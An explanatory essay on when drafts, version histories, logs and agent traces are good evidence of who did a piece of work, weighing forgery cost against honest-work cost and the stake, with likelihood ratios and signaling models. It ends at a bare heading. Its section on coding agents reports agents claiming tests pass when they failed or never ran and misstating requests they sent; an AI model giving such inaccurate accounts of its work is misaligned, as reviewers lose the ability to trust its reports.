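# Forgery cost and honest-work cost: when drafts, logs and traces show who did the work

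## What a process record is and what it is asked to prove

A process record is anything that someone offers as evidence of how a piece of work was made, such as a folder of drafts, a document's version history, a log of what a program did, or a page of written reasoning. The product is the finished essay, program, answer or model. Teachers, editors and software teams usually see only the product, but they often want to know who made it and how, so they turn to process records.

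A student might hand in an essay together with the file's version history. A company might ask a coding agent, an AI system that edits software on its own, to fix a bug in its login page, and the agent might return the changed code with a message that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The teacher and the company's reviewer each have a product that looks fine and a record that came with it, and each must decide how much the record adds.

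### The student's version history

Online word processors automatically save earlier versions of a document. Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, a help page for its office software, explains how to see who last updated a document and when, and how to open an earlier version. Sayers (2023), in *A simple hack to ChatGPT-proof assignments using Google Drive*, described an essay's log as showing every sentence added, typo corrected and awkward passage rephrased or deleted, with the time and user account beside each change.

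Sayers, a lecturer at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, had made students work in shared files for years, mostly to see who had contributed to group projects. After the release of ChatGPT, he proposed the same rule as a general defence of the essay. Students would do all their writing, down to the keystroke, in one file under their university login. A text from a ghostwriter or a machine would then appear as a single pasted block. If the student retyped it, the history would show one steady run from the first word to the last, and Sayers argued that no human writes that way.

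Many universities now advise students to keep records of their writing process for their own protection. Texas A&M University Writing Center's *Protecting Against Accusations of Inappropriate AI Use* describes evidence of the creative process as one of the best ways to convince a doubter, on the grounds that very few people can produce academic writing without notes and drafts. Loughborough University's *Guidance to Students on how to acknowledge, describe and reference the use* of generative AI strongly recommends keeping plans, drafts and sketches. Instructors can also use these records against students, and *Guidance for Faculty on Addressing AI-Related Academic Integrity Issues*, from Harvard's Bok Center, lists revision history among the data that can support a misconduct case. Stanislaus State's *Foundational Policy* requires students to keep not only a version history but also separate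 notes and outlines from before they began drafting.

Demand for process records grew because the finished text no longer showed who had written it. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism detectors, describes the change in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. A copied paragraph had a dated source, and a hearing panel could compare the two. Generated text has no source to find, and the software meant to detect it makes mistakes. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. He also cites research for England's higher education regulator, based on 244 staff and 91 students, which concluded that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own.

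*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop on assessment in computing courses, concludes that if the artifact is no longer evidence of learning, the process behind it becomes the candidate replacement. Participants listed many kinds of process evidence, including chat logs with AI systems, drafts, the saved stages of a program, time on task and written reflections. The organisers had also prepared a room on how to get trustworthy process evidence, including how to know that the documentation is not itself AI-generated. They never opened the room because they needed its facilitator elsewhere to balance the numbers, but the questions came up in other sessions.

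One dispute over a school essay has reached a federal court. The Chinese-language *World Journal* (世界新聞網), in *與AI同行／高中生被控AI作弊 家長提告學區*, relays the San Francisco Chronicle's account of a tenth-grader in Palo Alto, California, who handed in an essay on Arthur Miller's *The Crucible*. His teacher allegedly relied on a detector's estimate that AI had probably written 76 percent of it. The school made him rewrite the essay in class, and he got a D. His family submitted drafts, timestamps and the Google Docs history, in a file of evidence that grew to 1,162 pages, and later offered to drop the matter if he received a B. The district declined, and in May 2026 the father sued, alleging that his son had been falsely accused. Neither side seems to have lacked records, but they disagreed about what the records proved.

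### The agent's trace

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself. A language-model agent, such as the coding agent, combines a model with software called a harness, which turns some of the model's output into actions. The harness gives the model the task and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, such as "run the test suite", the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

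Each such request is a tool call. AAIF's *agent observability what to track first* describes a tool call as the point where model output becomes action, and its examples include a search, a file edit, a shell command and a payment. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before an answer or a tool call. For the login fault, it might read, "The error appears only when the password field is empty, so I should look at the check on that field."

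Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trace as the full record of a single attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may close with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a coding agent may write "the tests pass" in its final message when the tests failed or never ran.

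In a trace, the harness can record the tool calls and their results as they happen, but the model writes the reasoning and the closing summary. A self-written trace is an agent's own account of its steps, and an independent log is a record from a system that the agent cannot alter. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent reported a search in the region Montreal, but the request it sent named Ashburn. A separate log of the requests exposes this mismatch, but it does not show the agent's reasons. Two runs of their agent, which diagnoses database failures, might make the same check, one because it planned to test every layer in turn and the other because a code in the error message pointed there. The logged calls would be the same in both runs, and any stated reason would still be the agent's own account.

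A reviewer could ignore the trace and rerun the tests. This is often a good check on the product, but it doesn't show whether the agent diagnosed the fault, copied somebody's patch, or wrote code that passes only these particular tests.

### Four claims that one record may have to carry

The statement "I did this work, and here is the history" contains at least four claims: that time passed, that certain actions took place, that a certain person or system performed them, and that this person or system came up with the solution. These claims need different evidence, and a record can be excellent evidence for one and almost no evidence for another.

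*Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a technical format for authorship records, in which software on the writer's computer seals successive states of a document into a chain without storing the text. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and is not itself a standard. A later version, *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* (Condrey, 2026), is labelled "Experimental". The proposal is useful here because a section Condrey added in a revision separates, with unusual care, what the scheme proves from what a reader may only infer and from what the scheme does not support at all.

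*Time passed.* If the first entry in a student's history dates from Monday and the last from Thursday, the file existed in some form across those days, provided the clock was right. Google's servers set the time for a Google document, but a student can reset the clock on a laptop. Condrey's scheme therefore treats local timestamps as untrusted and relies on a computation that nobody can finish before a minimum time has passed. Condrey lists this lower bound among the things the scheme proves and calls it "Minimum Effort Cost". The name overstates the effort involved, since a computer can run the computation unattended.

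A process record may be asked to prove that certain actions took place. A version history can establish that 400 words arrived at once, or that the writer replaced one paragraph with another. An independent log can establish that a coding agent opened a file, changed eleven lines and started the test suite. The risk is that the record has been altered or is incomplete. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI-text detection, notes that a valid cryptographic signature does not by itself establish that the recorded history is true or complete. For example, a signed log of one window does not show what happened in another.

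*A certain person or system performed them.* The version history links changes to an account. Sayers insisted on the university login because a student could give a throwaway account to a ghostwriter. Condrey's records are tied to a cryptographic key, and he says that a key does not identify a legal person without outside proof of identity. He classes the claim that one continuous actor did the typing as a statistical inference. Supervision mostly solves this problem for students, since an invigilator can see who is at the keyboard. A harness that logs which model produced each request does much the same for the agent.

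*This person or system originated the solution.* A record can establish beyond reasonable doubt when the work was done, what was done and who did it, without showing where the idea came from. Suppose the student writes for three hours in a supervised room, on a university computer, and the log contains every pause and correction. She may still be reproducing from memory an essay that a language model wrote the night before. Her claim of authorship would then be false even though the record is genuine. The coding agent's log can be equally sound when the model memorized the repair from its training data, since recalling it requires no tool call. If the agent had downloaded the patch during the run, a complete log would contain the download, because the log covers what passes between the model and its tools, just as the version history covers what passes between the student and the file.

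Condrey accepts this limit. The revised draft says that a richly irregular typing rhythm is "consistent with human input," not "proven human thought." In the abstract of the same draft, however, Condrey goes further and promises to distinguish human-generated keystrokes from algorithmic generation. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the abstract is about typing and the later section is about thinking, and readers of authorship certificates will not always make that distinction. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing platform that logs activity and issues certificates, defines authenticity more cautiously, as a match between a document's production history and the claims made about authorship and AI use. Under that definition, someone has to state those claims before authenticity can be assessed.

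Not every reader needs all four claims. Sayers needed only the performer to find out which member of a group had done nothing. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent ran the tests needs the actions. A teacher who grades an essay as evidence of learning needs the origin, which is the only claim the record does not establish by itself. The teacher has to infer it, usually by reasoning about cost.

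### The central claim

The honest-work cost is the time, money, effort or computation a given person or agent needs to do the work. It varies between workers, so a fluent writer may need an afternoon for an essay that takes a classmate a week. The forgery cost is what the person or agent needs to obtain the product without doing the work and to add a record that passes the check actually applied. The stake is what the person or agent gains if the record is accepted. For the student, this is a grade or escape from a misconduct finding. A coding agent's developers may reward it in training for runs that a grader accepts, and the firm that sells the agent gains when customers accept them.

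The definition specifies "the check actually applied" because the forgery cost depends on the reader as well as on the file. East Central College's *Using Google Docs to Detect Students' AI Usage* tells teachers that a real history should have lots of entries and a generated one very few. LSAC's *One Idea for Tackling the ChatGPT Challenge in Education*, from the body that runs the American law school admission test, describes a hypothetical student who adds one generated paragraph every ten minutes. That student would get past a teacher who counts entries. A teacher who replays the history as Sayers would, looking for detours and second thoughts, would catch the fake because the essay grew in perfect order.

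A process record is strong evidence that someone did the work only when faking a consistent record would take more effort than doing the work.

The claim is appealing because an honest student produces the record without extra work. The software saves her false starts as she writes. A forger who begins with a finished text has to invent a plausible first draft, clumsy sentences that later improve, an order in which the ideas arrived, and times of day to match. The same is true of agents. A harness routinely logs real tool calls, while a false account needs invented results that agree with one another and with the final code. Forgery doesn't have to be impossible for the claim to hold. Condrey's stated aim is evidence that is "expensive to fake, not impossible". If forging takes more work than doing the task honestly, a cheat who wants to save effort has no reason to forge.

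Teachers reached a version of the idea without any theory. *Using Google Doc "Versions" to Detect Student Originality vs. AI Abuse*, a tip for staff at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, concedes that a student could copy in a text one word or sentence at a time. It calls this a self-inflicted penalty because the student must take time to cheat. LSAC says that faking a history raises the effort "substantially", and East Central College says that it "will require more work".

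These guides compare the work of forging a history with the work of pasting in a finished text, but the central claim compares it with the work of writing the essay. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest writing takes ten hours, pasting a generated essay takes five minutes, and typing that essay in over two evenings with some staged corrections takes two hours. Staging takes twenty-four times as long as pasting, which may well deter a student in a hurry. But it takes only a fifth as long as writing, so by the standard of the central claim, the resulting history is not yet strong evidence of ten hours' work.

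## How the cost of forgery gives a record its weight

The central claim uses three premises to get from hours of effort to strength of evidence. The first is that a record's weight equals its likelihood ratio. The second is that this ratio depends on how many people who did not do the work produce a record anyway. The third is that the number of such people depends on the forgery cost. All three premises hold up fairly well. The weak point is the choice of the honest-work cost as the figure to compare with the forgery cost.

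### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a record is the probability of having it if the person did the work, divided by the probability of having it if they did not. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good considered a criminal trial and could not see how the weight of a piece of evidence could depend on anything except its probability given guilt and its probability given innocence. He also required that the final probability of guilt depend only on that weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight must rise with the likelihood ratio. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) defend the same measure for evidence in court in *The Bayes' factor*.

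The ratio applies to the odds of a claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

Odds after seeing the record = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

If honest and dishonest students are equally likely to hand in a version history, the ratio is 1, and the history doesn't change the odds that a student wrote the essay, however detailed it is. A high ratio does not guarantee a high final probability. A record with a ratio of 45 raises a teacher's probability that the student wrote the essay from 0.8 to about 0.99, but if the teacher started at 0.1, it raises it only to about 0.83.

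Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where the team scored evidence on a logarithmic scale so that they could add the weights of independent pieces. Their unit was the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and one multiplies them by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

### One class, three rates of forgery

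Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays and good reason to think 800 of the students did their own work. The prior probability that any one student did so is then 0.8. Suppose also that 90 percent of the honest students, or 720, have a version history to show. These figures are invented, as are all the student figures in this section.

If 2 percent of the 200 non-workers forge a history, the teacher sees 724 histories, four of them fake. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.02, or 45, and a student with a history has done the work with a probability of about 0.99. If 60 percent forge one, there are 120 fakes and 720 genuine histories. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.86, only slightly above the teacher's starting estimate. If 95 percent forge one, the ratio is slightly below 1, so a history is slight evidence that the student did not do the work. This can happen because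 forgers make a record on purpose, whereas an honest student has one only if she happened to write in the right program.

| Non-workers who forge | Likelihood ratio of a record | Probability of honest work, record present | Probability of honest work, record missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On Turing's scale, the same history gives about 16.5 decibans of evidence in the student's favor in the first row and 1.8 in the second. In the third, it gives about a quarter of a deciban against the student, which is too little to notice. The honest students and their files are the same across the rows, so a teacher couldn't tell which row applies by studying one genuine history.

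### What a missing record implies

The last column covers the 80 honest students who have no history, perhaps because they wrote on paper or drafted in one program and pasted the result into another. When only 2 percent of non-workers forge, 196 non-workers have no history either, so 80 of the 276 students without a history are honest. The probability that one of these students did the work is therefore about 0.29, down from 0.8, and this lower figure applies even to the honest students, who did the same work as their classmates. When 60 percent of non-workers forge, 80 non-workers have no history, and the probability is 0.50.

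An honest student without a record is worst off when records are most trustworthy. The final probabilities must average 0.8 across the class, so if having a record raises most students to 0.99, not having one must lower the rest a long way. But when almost every student who didn't do the work forges a record, having no record becomes a mild sign of honesty.

How much a missing record counts against someone depends mainly on how common records are among honest people. If only half of the honest students had histories, a history would have a ratio of 25 at the lowest forgery rate, and a student without one would have about a 0.67 probability of being honest. If 99 percent had them, the ratio would be about 50, hardly better than 45, but the probability for a student without one would fall to about 0.04. Universities that urge everyone to keep drafts therefore do little to strengthen the records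 students already have, but they make the few who ignore the advice look much more suspicious.

A teacher can reduce the risk of misreading a missing record by asking why it is missing. If a student always writes by hand, a missing version history is about equally likely whether or not she did the work, so it should hardly change the teacher's judgment. But a cheat can easily claim to write by hand too, so the teacher needs some evidence, such as the handwritten pages.

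### How many people would forge

The philosopher Don Fallis uses the same kind of reasoning in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, which argues that faked video reduces the information viewers get from all videos. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, recounts his analogy with snakes. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same colouring as the venomous coral snake. How much a predator can learn from the colouring depends on how probable it is on a venomous snake and on a harmless one. The mimics make it more probable on a harmless snake, so the predator learns less from it.

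A teacher can't count how many fakes exist, though. Harris asks whether fakes damage evidence because they exist, because people are able to make them, or because they are likely to appear. He rejects the first answer with an example. A genuine video shows a politician using a slur. The politician's opponents were about to fake such a video but dropped the plan when the real one turned up. Viewers who believed the video were right, but they could very easily have been fooled, even though no fake existed. Ability alone can't be the answer either, because anyone can lie and people still learn things from what others tell them. Harris settles on the third answer, propensity, which depends on people's ability and motive to make fakes and on how readily others remove them.

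That seems the right way to read the ratio's denominator. The 2 percent in the table estimates what people who didn't do the work tend to do, so it should differ between settings even when the software is the same. In Harris's example, people have a reason to fake a politician's slur but hardly any to fake a platitude. Likewise, a version history for an ungraded exercise deserves more trust than an identical one for a final essay.

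The cost of forging a record affects whether anyone has enough reason to forge it. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) gives the popular version of this idea, that people trust video partly because faking it is costly and slow. Harris points out that film studios could fabricate convincing footage long before deepfakes, but at great expense. Deepfake tools gave more people sufficient reason to do it.

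Economists have built the same link into formal models. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) describes a model by Navin Kartik in which a sender incurs a cost for any message that misrepresents what she knows. This cost could represent the effort of fabricating data, and it affects how much deception remains when both sides play their best strategies. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), a higher cost of lying also leads the sender to distort less. If a separate penalty on deception is small, the sender even benefits from the higher cost, because she saves more by distorting less than she loses from the increase. Both results concern how far a message strays from the truth. A teacher reading a version history needs to know how many students would forge one, which depends on how the cost differs between students.

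In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) model true evidence as free and false evidence as having a cost that depends on the person's real situation, skill at gaming the system and discomfort about lying. Earlier theory mostly assumed that a person either had a piece of evidence and could show it freely, or could not produce it at all. Their examples of forgery include families who give a false address to get a child into a better school. In their model, people forge when their cost is below some threshold, so a fall in the cost adds forgers only if it brings more people below that threshold. Suppose that forging a history would bring each non-worker a benefit worth 15 hours of effort. A new tool that cuts the forgery cost from 100 hours to 20 would change nothing, but a further cut to 10 hours could turn all of them into forgers.

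### The forger's choice

To find that threshold, let W be the honest-work cost for one person, F the forgery cost, B the stake and P the expected penalty for forging, all measured in hours of effort the person would give up. The person has three options.

- Do the work and hand in the genuine record, for a gain of B − W.
- Forge, for a gain of B − F − P.
- Do neither, for a gain of zero. This includes handing in a borrowed essay with no record, and B is then whatever an accepted record adds to that.

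Forging is better than working when F + P is less than W, and better than doing neither when F + P is less than B. It is the best option exactly when both conditions hold.

F covers the cost of passing the reader's check, but the forger can still be caught later, by a second reader or by a question in class that the student cannot answer. If this happens with probability d, the forger loses the stake B and suffers a further sanction S. P is therefore d × (B + S), plus any discomfort the forger feels about lying.

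The student from the earlier example would need ten hours to write the essay and two to stage a retyping. If she values the grade at 15 hours and avoiding a misconduct finding at another 40, exposure would lose her the equivalent of 55 hours. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected penalty P is 5.5 hours. Adding the two hours of retyping gives 7.5, which is less than ten, so she forges. At 20 percent, P is 11 hours and the total is 13, so she writes the essay.

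The rule also shows where the numbers in the likelihood ratio come from. The denominator covers only people who did not do the work. If they followed the rule, they skipped the work because forging or doing neither was a better option, and their choice between those two depended on whether F + P is less than B. Among these people, the honest-work cost has no further influence on who forges. It affects the prior probability instead, because it helps determine who does the work in the first place.

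The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how the cost of forgery compares with the stake, which the central claim leaves out. Condrey, who proposed the format for authorship records, uses both this comparison and the one with honest work without separating them. His design goals include making forgery expensive relative to genuine creation. Later in the same draft, he asks for a cost out of proportion to any benefit gained and says that rational forgers will not try when the cost exceeds the potential gain. The second standard is the right one for judging a record, and it implies that no single threshold suits every reader. Condrey's sample policy accepts a record if forging it would take at least an hour and $100, and if the typing meets a minimum level of unpredictability. A hundred dollars may be plenty for a weekly exercise but is surely too little for a doctoral thesis.

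### When forging costs more than working and people forge anyway

A high forgery cost is not enough to make a record strong evidence, although the reasoning behind the central claim suggests that it is. Read strictly, the "only when" in that claim makes it only a requirement. The first reason it isn't enough is that the honest-work cost depends on who does the work.

Under the rule, a student will not forge if F is greater than her own W. But a teacher does not know her W. The teacher knows roughly how long the essay takes an ordinary student, and the students who look for alternatives are disproportionately those who need much longer. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 students need ten hours for the essay and 100 would need thirty. A convincing forgery takes twelve hours, and there is no penalty. The forgery takes longer than the essay ordinarily does, so the central claim's condition seems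 to hold.

If the grade is worth 11 hours, the 900 write the essay, the other 100 give up, and every record is genuine. If the grade is worth 15 hours, the 100 still won't spend 30 hours writing the essay, but they will spend 12 forging a record. Since all of them forge and 90 percent of the honest students have records, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and a record is no longer useful as evidence that a student did the work. The probability that a student with a record did the work is about 0.89, compared with the 0.90 the teacher could have estimated without checking any records.

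The extreme case is someone who cannot do the work at all. W is then infinite, and only the stake limits how much that person will put into a forgery. An AI agent is in this position when its developers have set it an impossible task.

An honest record may also cost something to produce, and this can defeat the claim even when the person bears every cost. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, gives an example in which complying with a rule costs a firm $100,000. Each firm must then present agreed evidence of compliance to a review board or pay a fine. Preparing that evidence costs a compliant firm $20,000 and any other firm $140,000. If the fine is $130,000, a firm that broke the rule would rather pay it than fake the evidence, so the board sees evidence only from compliant firms. If the fine is $150,000, faking the evidence is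 cheaper, and a firm that broke the rule would present the same evidence as a compliant one.

In a footnote, Sanchirico then adds firms for which compliance costs $125,000. At the higher fine, complying and preparing the genuine evidence costs them $145,000 in total, while forgery costs $140,000. So they forge, even though forging costs $15,000 more than compliance alone. The board receives the same evidence from every firm and cannot tell which ones complied.

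To cover this case, we have to add the cost of producing the genuine record to W. That cost is close to zero for a version history that software saves automatically, but larger for a student who has to assemble a file for a dispute, as the family in Palo Alto did.

Sanchirico can accept evidence that does not separate the honest from the dishonest because the regulator wants compliance, and gets it from the firms that can comply most cheaply. Firms with the lower compliance cost still comply at the higher fine, because compliance plus genuine evidence costs them $120,000 and the fake would cost $140,000. A university that only wanted more students to write their own essays could take the same view of version histories. If version histories were hard to forge, more students would write their own essays, and the prior probability that any given student had done so would rise. But a teacher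 grading a particular student needs to know whether that student wrote the essay.

To carry weight, a record must be cheaper to produce for those who complied than for those who didn't; a high cost alone is not enough. Sanchirico considers evidence that costs every firm $50, whatever it did, and evidence that costs every firm a million dollars. All firms would present the first and none would present the second, so neither would influence behaviour. Economists had already developed this point for costly signals in general.

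### When forging is cheap and the record is still informative

The strict reading also fails, because penalties alone can keep an easy forgery rare. The student who could stage an essay in two hours chose to write it once the chance of exposure reached 20 percent, and she would break even at a little under 15 percent. A classmate who would need 30 hours to write the essay is harder to deter. His limit is the 15 hours that the grade is worth, so he forges until the chance of exposure reaches about 24 percent.

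These figures depend much more on the chance of exposure than on the harshness of the sanction. If nobody can establish that a history is fake, P is zero even where the sanction is expulsion. Sanchirico makes this objection to the idea that perjury laws explain why courts can rely on testimony. A court would first need more evidence to show that the witness lied, and the same question of reliability would arise about that evidence. He adds that American prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, especially over civil cases, and that perjury is by many accounts common. Penalties can therefore substitute for a high forgery cost only if there is other evidence of forgery that is hard to suppress.

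A record that is easy to forge can also stay informative if people don't want to forge it. Harris imagines a society of saints who have every tool for making fakes but no temptation to use them. Their pictures and videos would be as trustworthy as if the tools did not exist. Habgood-Coote (2023) makes a more realistic version of the point in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, arguing that deepfakes look much less alarming once we consider the social norms that govern recordings. Such norms probably restrain many students, but they are less help with the students the teacher is worried about, since a student who has handed in somebody else's essay has already broken one.

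A third reason forgery may be rare is that students don't expect anybody to open the version history, so they have no reason to fake it. The first teacher to look through the histories after a deadline may find a pasted block in nearly every dishonest file, even though a fake would have taken only an evening. In the terms of the rule, these students assume the record's stake is zero. This advantage lasts only until students learn that the teacher reads histories. The record then has a stake, and the rate of forgery rises from the figure in the top row of the table towards those in the lower rows.

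The ratio is so unstable because people who supply evidence about their own conduct have an interest in what others conclude from it, and they adjust when the rules change. A likelihood ratio that a university measured before it began to rely on version histories may therefore be badly out of date a year later. Sanchirico contrasts this with physics, where a physicist can work out what an observation implies and rely on the answer next year, because molecules do not respond to the physicist's conclusions.

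A record can remain good evidence even when forgery becomes easier and fakes more common. Atencia-Linares (2022) replies to Fallis in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* that deepfakes may increase the number of false positives while the threat to knowledge stays negligible. The upper end of the table supports this, since doubling the forgery rate from 2 to 4 percent halves the likelihood ratio from 45 to 22.5 but lowers the probability of honest work only from 0.994 to 0.989. The argument is much weaker for a graded essay when a good forgery tool is on the market, because the forgery rate might rise from 2 percent to 60.

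### Tools that forge many records

So far each forger has done all the work of a forgery. Software changes this because many forgers can share a tool that someone writes once. Suppose that a program which turns a finished essay into a plausible version history takes 200 hours to build and half an hour to use. A student who builds it for a single essay spends about twenty times the ten hours she would have needed to write the essay honestly. If 22 students split the work of building it, each spends less than ten hours in total, and if 400 do, each spends one hour.

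A record can thus pass the central claim's test for any student working alone but fail it for the class, because somebody in another country may already have gone to the trouble of building a tool that forges it. When a teacher considers whether a student would forge the record, the relevant cost is therefore that of using the tool, not of building it.

Forgers who reuse a program take a risk, because the histories it produces may share a pattern. A reader who learns to recognise that pattern can reject all of those histories. This raises P for every user of the program, at least until its next version.

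Condrey claims in his draft that its records make mass forgery impractical, because faking a ten-hour session means running the scheme's timing computation for at least ten hours. That is right for one record, but a forger with sixty machines can produce sixty records in the same ten hours. At the draft's example price of $0.085 an hour for a rented machine, the machine time for each record would cost about 85 cents, plus electricity. Nearly all of the cost in Condrey's reference calculation comes from the forger's own time, which he values at $50 an hour for as long as the computation lasts. That adds $500 to a ten-hour record. But the machines run unattended, so the forger doesn't spend ten hours of her own time on each record. She would still have to imitate human typing, and the difficulty of doing that matters much more than the wait.

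Forgery costs also fall with time. Under the draft, verifiers should reduce estimates more than a year old by about 30 percent for each year that has passed, so $500 becomes roughly $120 after four years. Condrey writes that a record that meets the threshold is "proven expensive to forge", which he distinguishes from being authentic. The decision rule supports this distinction, since a forgery cost alone doesn't show how large the stake was or how many people were tempted.

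When forgery takes very little effort, a lack of motive also offers less protection against it. Harris imagines systems that produce fakes automatically with no regard for their subject. If a writing program could attach an invented history to any text at the press of a button, even the ungraded exercise would need a second look, because someone with almost nothing to gain might still find it worth faking.

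### When AI makes the work cheaper too

AI can also reduce the time the work takes, but whether it lowers W depends on what counts as the work. If the assignment is to write an essay without help, W stays at ten hours and only F falls. If the assignment allows AI, an honest student may finish in one hour, and spending two hours on a forgery would seem pointless. Her record is then credible evidence of one hour of assisted work, but a teacher who reads it as evidence of ten hours of unaided thought has misunderstood what she was claiming.

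Evidence can weaken even when W and F fall together, as the class of 1,000 shows. In the version where every record was genuine, 900 students needed ten hours to do the work and 100 needed thirty, a forgery took twelve, and the grade was worth 11. Now divide the work and forgery times by ten. The work takes most students one hour and the others three, a forgery takes 1.2 hours, and the grade is still worth 11. Forging still takes 20 percent longer than honest work does for most students. But the 100 slower students, who previously gave up, now forge because it saves them almost two hours. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9.

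A degree or a job is worth about as much as it was before the software arrived, so as forgery gets easier, more people who would once have given up the attempt find a fake worth making.

### The claim that survives

The central claim is right in one special case. If penalties are negligible, if people care only about effort, if genuine records are free, and if the stake is large enough to make the work worthwhile for everyone, then each person forges exactly when forging is cheaper than his or her own honest work. Many discussions of version histories seem to take something like this case for granted. For records in general, the strongest version that holds is this:

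*A process record is strong evidence that someone did the work when most people who do the work end up with such a record, and when few of those who do not do it expect to gain more from a forged one than it would cost them, penalties included.*

In this version, the forgery cost is what it would cost the next forger, using tools already available, to pass the check the reader actually applies. The honest-work cost still matters because it affects how many people skip the work, but a reader deciding how much weight to give a record has to start with what its owner stood to gain.

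## Costly signals, and what happened to job applications when writing became cheap

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence modeled how a costly act can serve as evidence in the job market. In his model, applicants know how able they are, but employers don't. Employers can see only whether an applicant has done something costly, such as finishing a degree, and they have to decide what to infer from it.

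### A price that only some applicants will pay

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all applicants are able and worth $100 a day to an employer, and the other half are less able and worth $60. An employer who can't tell them apart pays everyone the average, $80. Now suppose employers pay $100 to applicants who have a certificate that teaches nothing useful, and $60 to those who don't. The certificate raises pay by $40 a day. If earning it costs an able applicant the equivalent of $15 a day and a less able one $50, only the able applicants earn it, and employers find that they were right to pay certificate holders more.

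Suppose next that a preparation course cuts both costs by four fifths, to $3 and $10. Less able applicants still pay more than three times as much as able ones, but $10 is well below the reward, so everybody earns the certificate and employers go back to paying everybody $80. If the costs had tripled instead, to $45 and $150, nobody would have earned it. A signal separates the two groups only when it costs less able applicants more than the reward and able applicants less than the reward.

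Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* gives a popular version of this condition, that a reliable signal must cost fakers more to produce than it costs honest people. That is necessary here but not enough. The certificate that costs honest people $3 and fakers $10 meets the condition, but an employer can learn nothing from it.

Spence compares the costs to two different people of obtaining the same genuine signal. The central claim is about the costs to one person of doing the work and of forging the record of it. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a convincing fake certificate costs $60 once the preparation course is available. Nobody would buy one, since even a less able applicant can earn a real one for $10. The certificate is then excellent evidence that its holder earned it, as the central claim predicts, but no evidence that the holder is able.

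Spence's logic applies to process records if we sort people by whether they did the work instead of by ability. The record separates the two groups when the stake is higher than the cost of showing a genuine record but lower than the cost of forging one. This is the forger's decision rule from the reader's side. Unlike Spence's applicants, who can't choose their ability, a student can choose to write the essay.

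### Honest signals can be free

A signal can be convincing without burdening the honest sender, but many biologists thought that animal signals were convincing because of this burden. Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. According to this principle, a signal is honest because it is wasteful, and only a male in good condition can bear the waste.

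In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that honest signals need not be wasteful, even when signaller and receiver have conflicting interests. In their simplest model, an animal of quality *q* sends a signal claiming quality *s*. The signal costs nothing if *s* is no higher than *q*, and is lethal if *s* is higher. Every animal then signals its true quality, so receivers can rely on the signals, and no animal incurs a cost.

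Real costs are rarely so abrupt, but the result does not depend on that. Let H(*q*, *s*) be the benefit to an animal of quality *q* of being treated as quality *s*, and let D(*q*, *s*) be its cost of sending that signal. Honesty is stable when, for every other signal *s*,

H(*q*, *q*) − D(*q*, *q*) ≥ H(*q*, *s*) − D(*q*, *s*)

The honest animal's own cost, D(*q*, *q*), can be as close to zero as we like if the cost of exaggerating rises fast enough to cancel the benefit. Lachmann and his co-authors proved that this also holds for smooth cost functions. The cost can stay near zero for most of the range and then climb steeply around the animal's true quality. If the cost function cannot bend that sharply, honest animals must bear some cost.

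An automatically saved version history takes almost no effort for a student who wrote the essay. This doesn't weaken it as evidence, because its weight depends on how much effort a student who hadn't written the essay would need to produce the same history. A university therefore gains little by making honest records laborious. If a new rule requires ten pages of process notes, honest students have more work to do, and the record improves only if the notes are considerably harder to produce for students who didn't write their essays.

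Exaggeration is costly for different reasons in different species. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates, so the tail itself has to be costly to grow. Male sparrows have a black bib that seems to indicate fighting ability, although Lachmann and colleagues call the example somewhat contentious. The bib costs almost nothing to grow, but another sparrow can test it by coming closer or starting a fight, and birds attack those whose bibs overstate their strength. Lachmann and colleagues predict that signals will be cheap where the signaller and receiver have the same interests or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly elsewhere.

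A teacher who accepts a version history because it looks hard to fake is in the peahen's position, while one who can ask the student why she dropped her second argument is closer to the sparrow's. The difference affects how long a record is likely to stay useful. When the cost of a signal lies in producing it, signallers gain from finding easier ways to produce it, which can eventually destroy the signal. They cannot lower the cost themselves when receivers impose it. The drawback is that receivers respond to the signal they think was sent, so an honest sparrow whose bib is misread gets into fights it did not provoke. Students whose honest histories look odd to a suspicious reader run the same risk.

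### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

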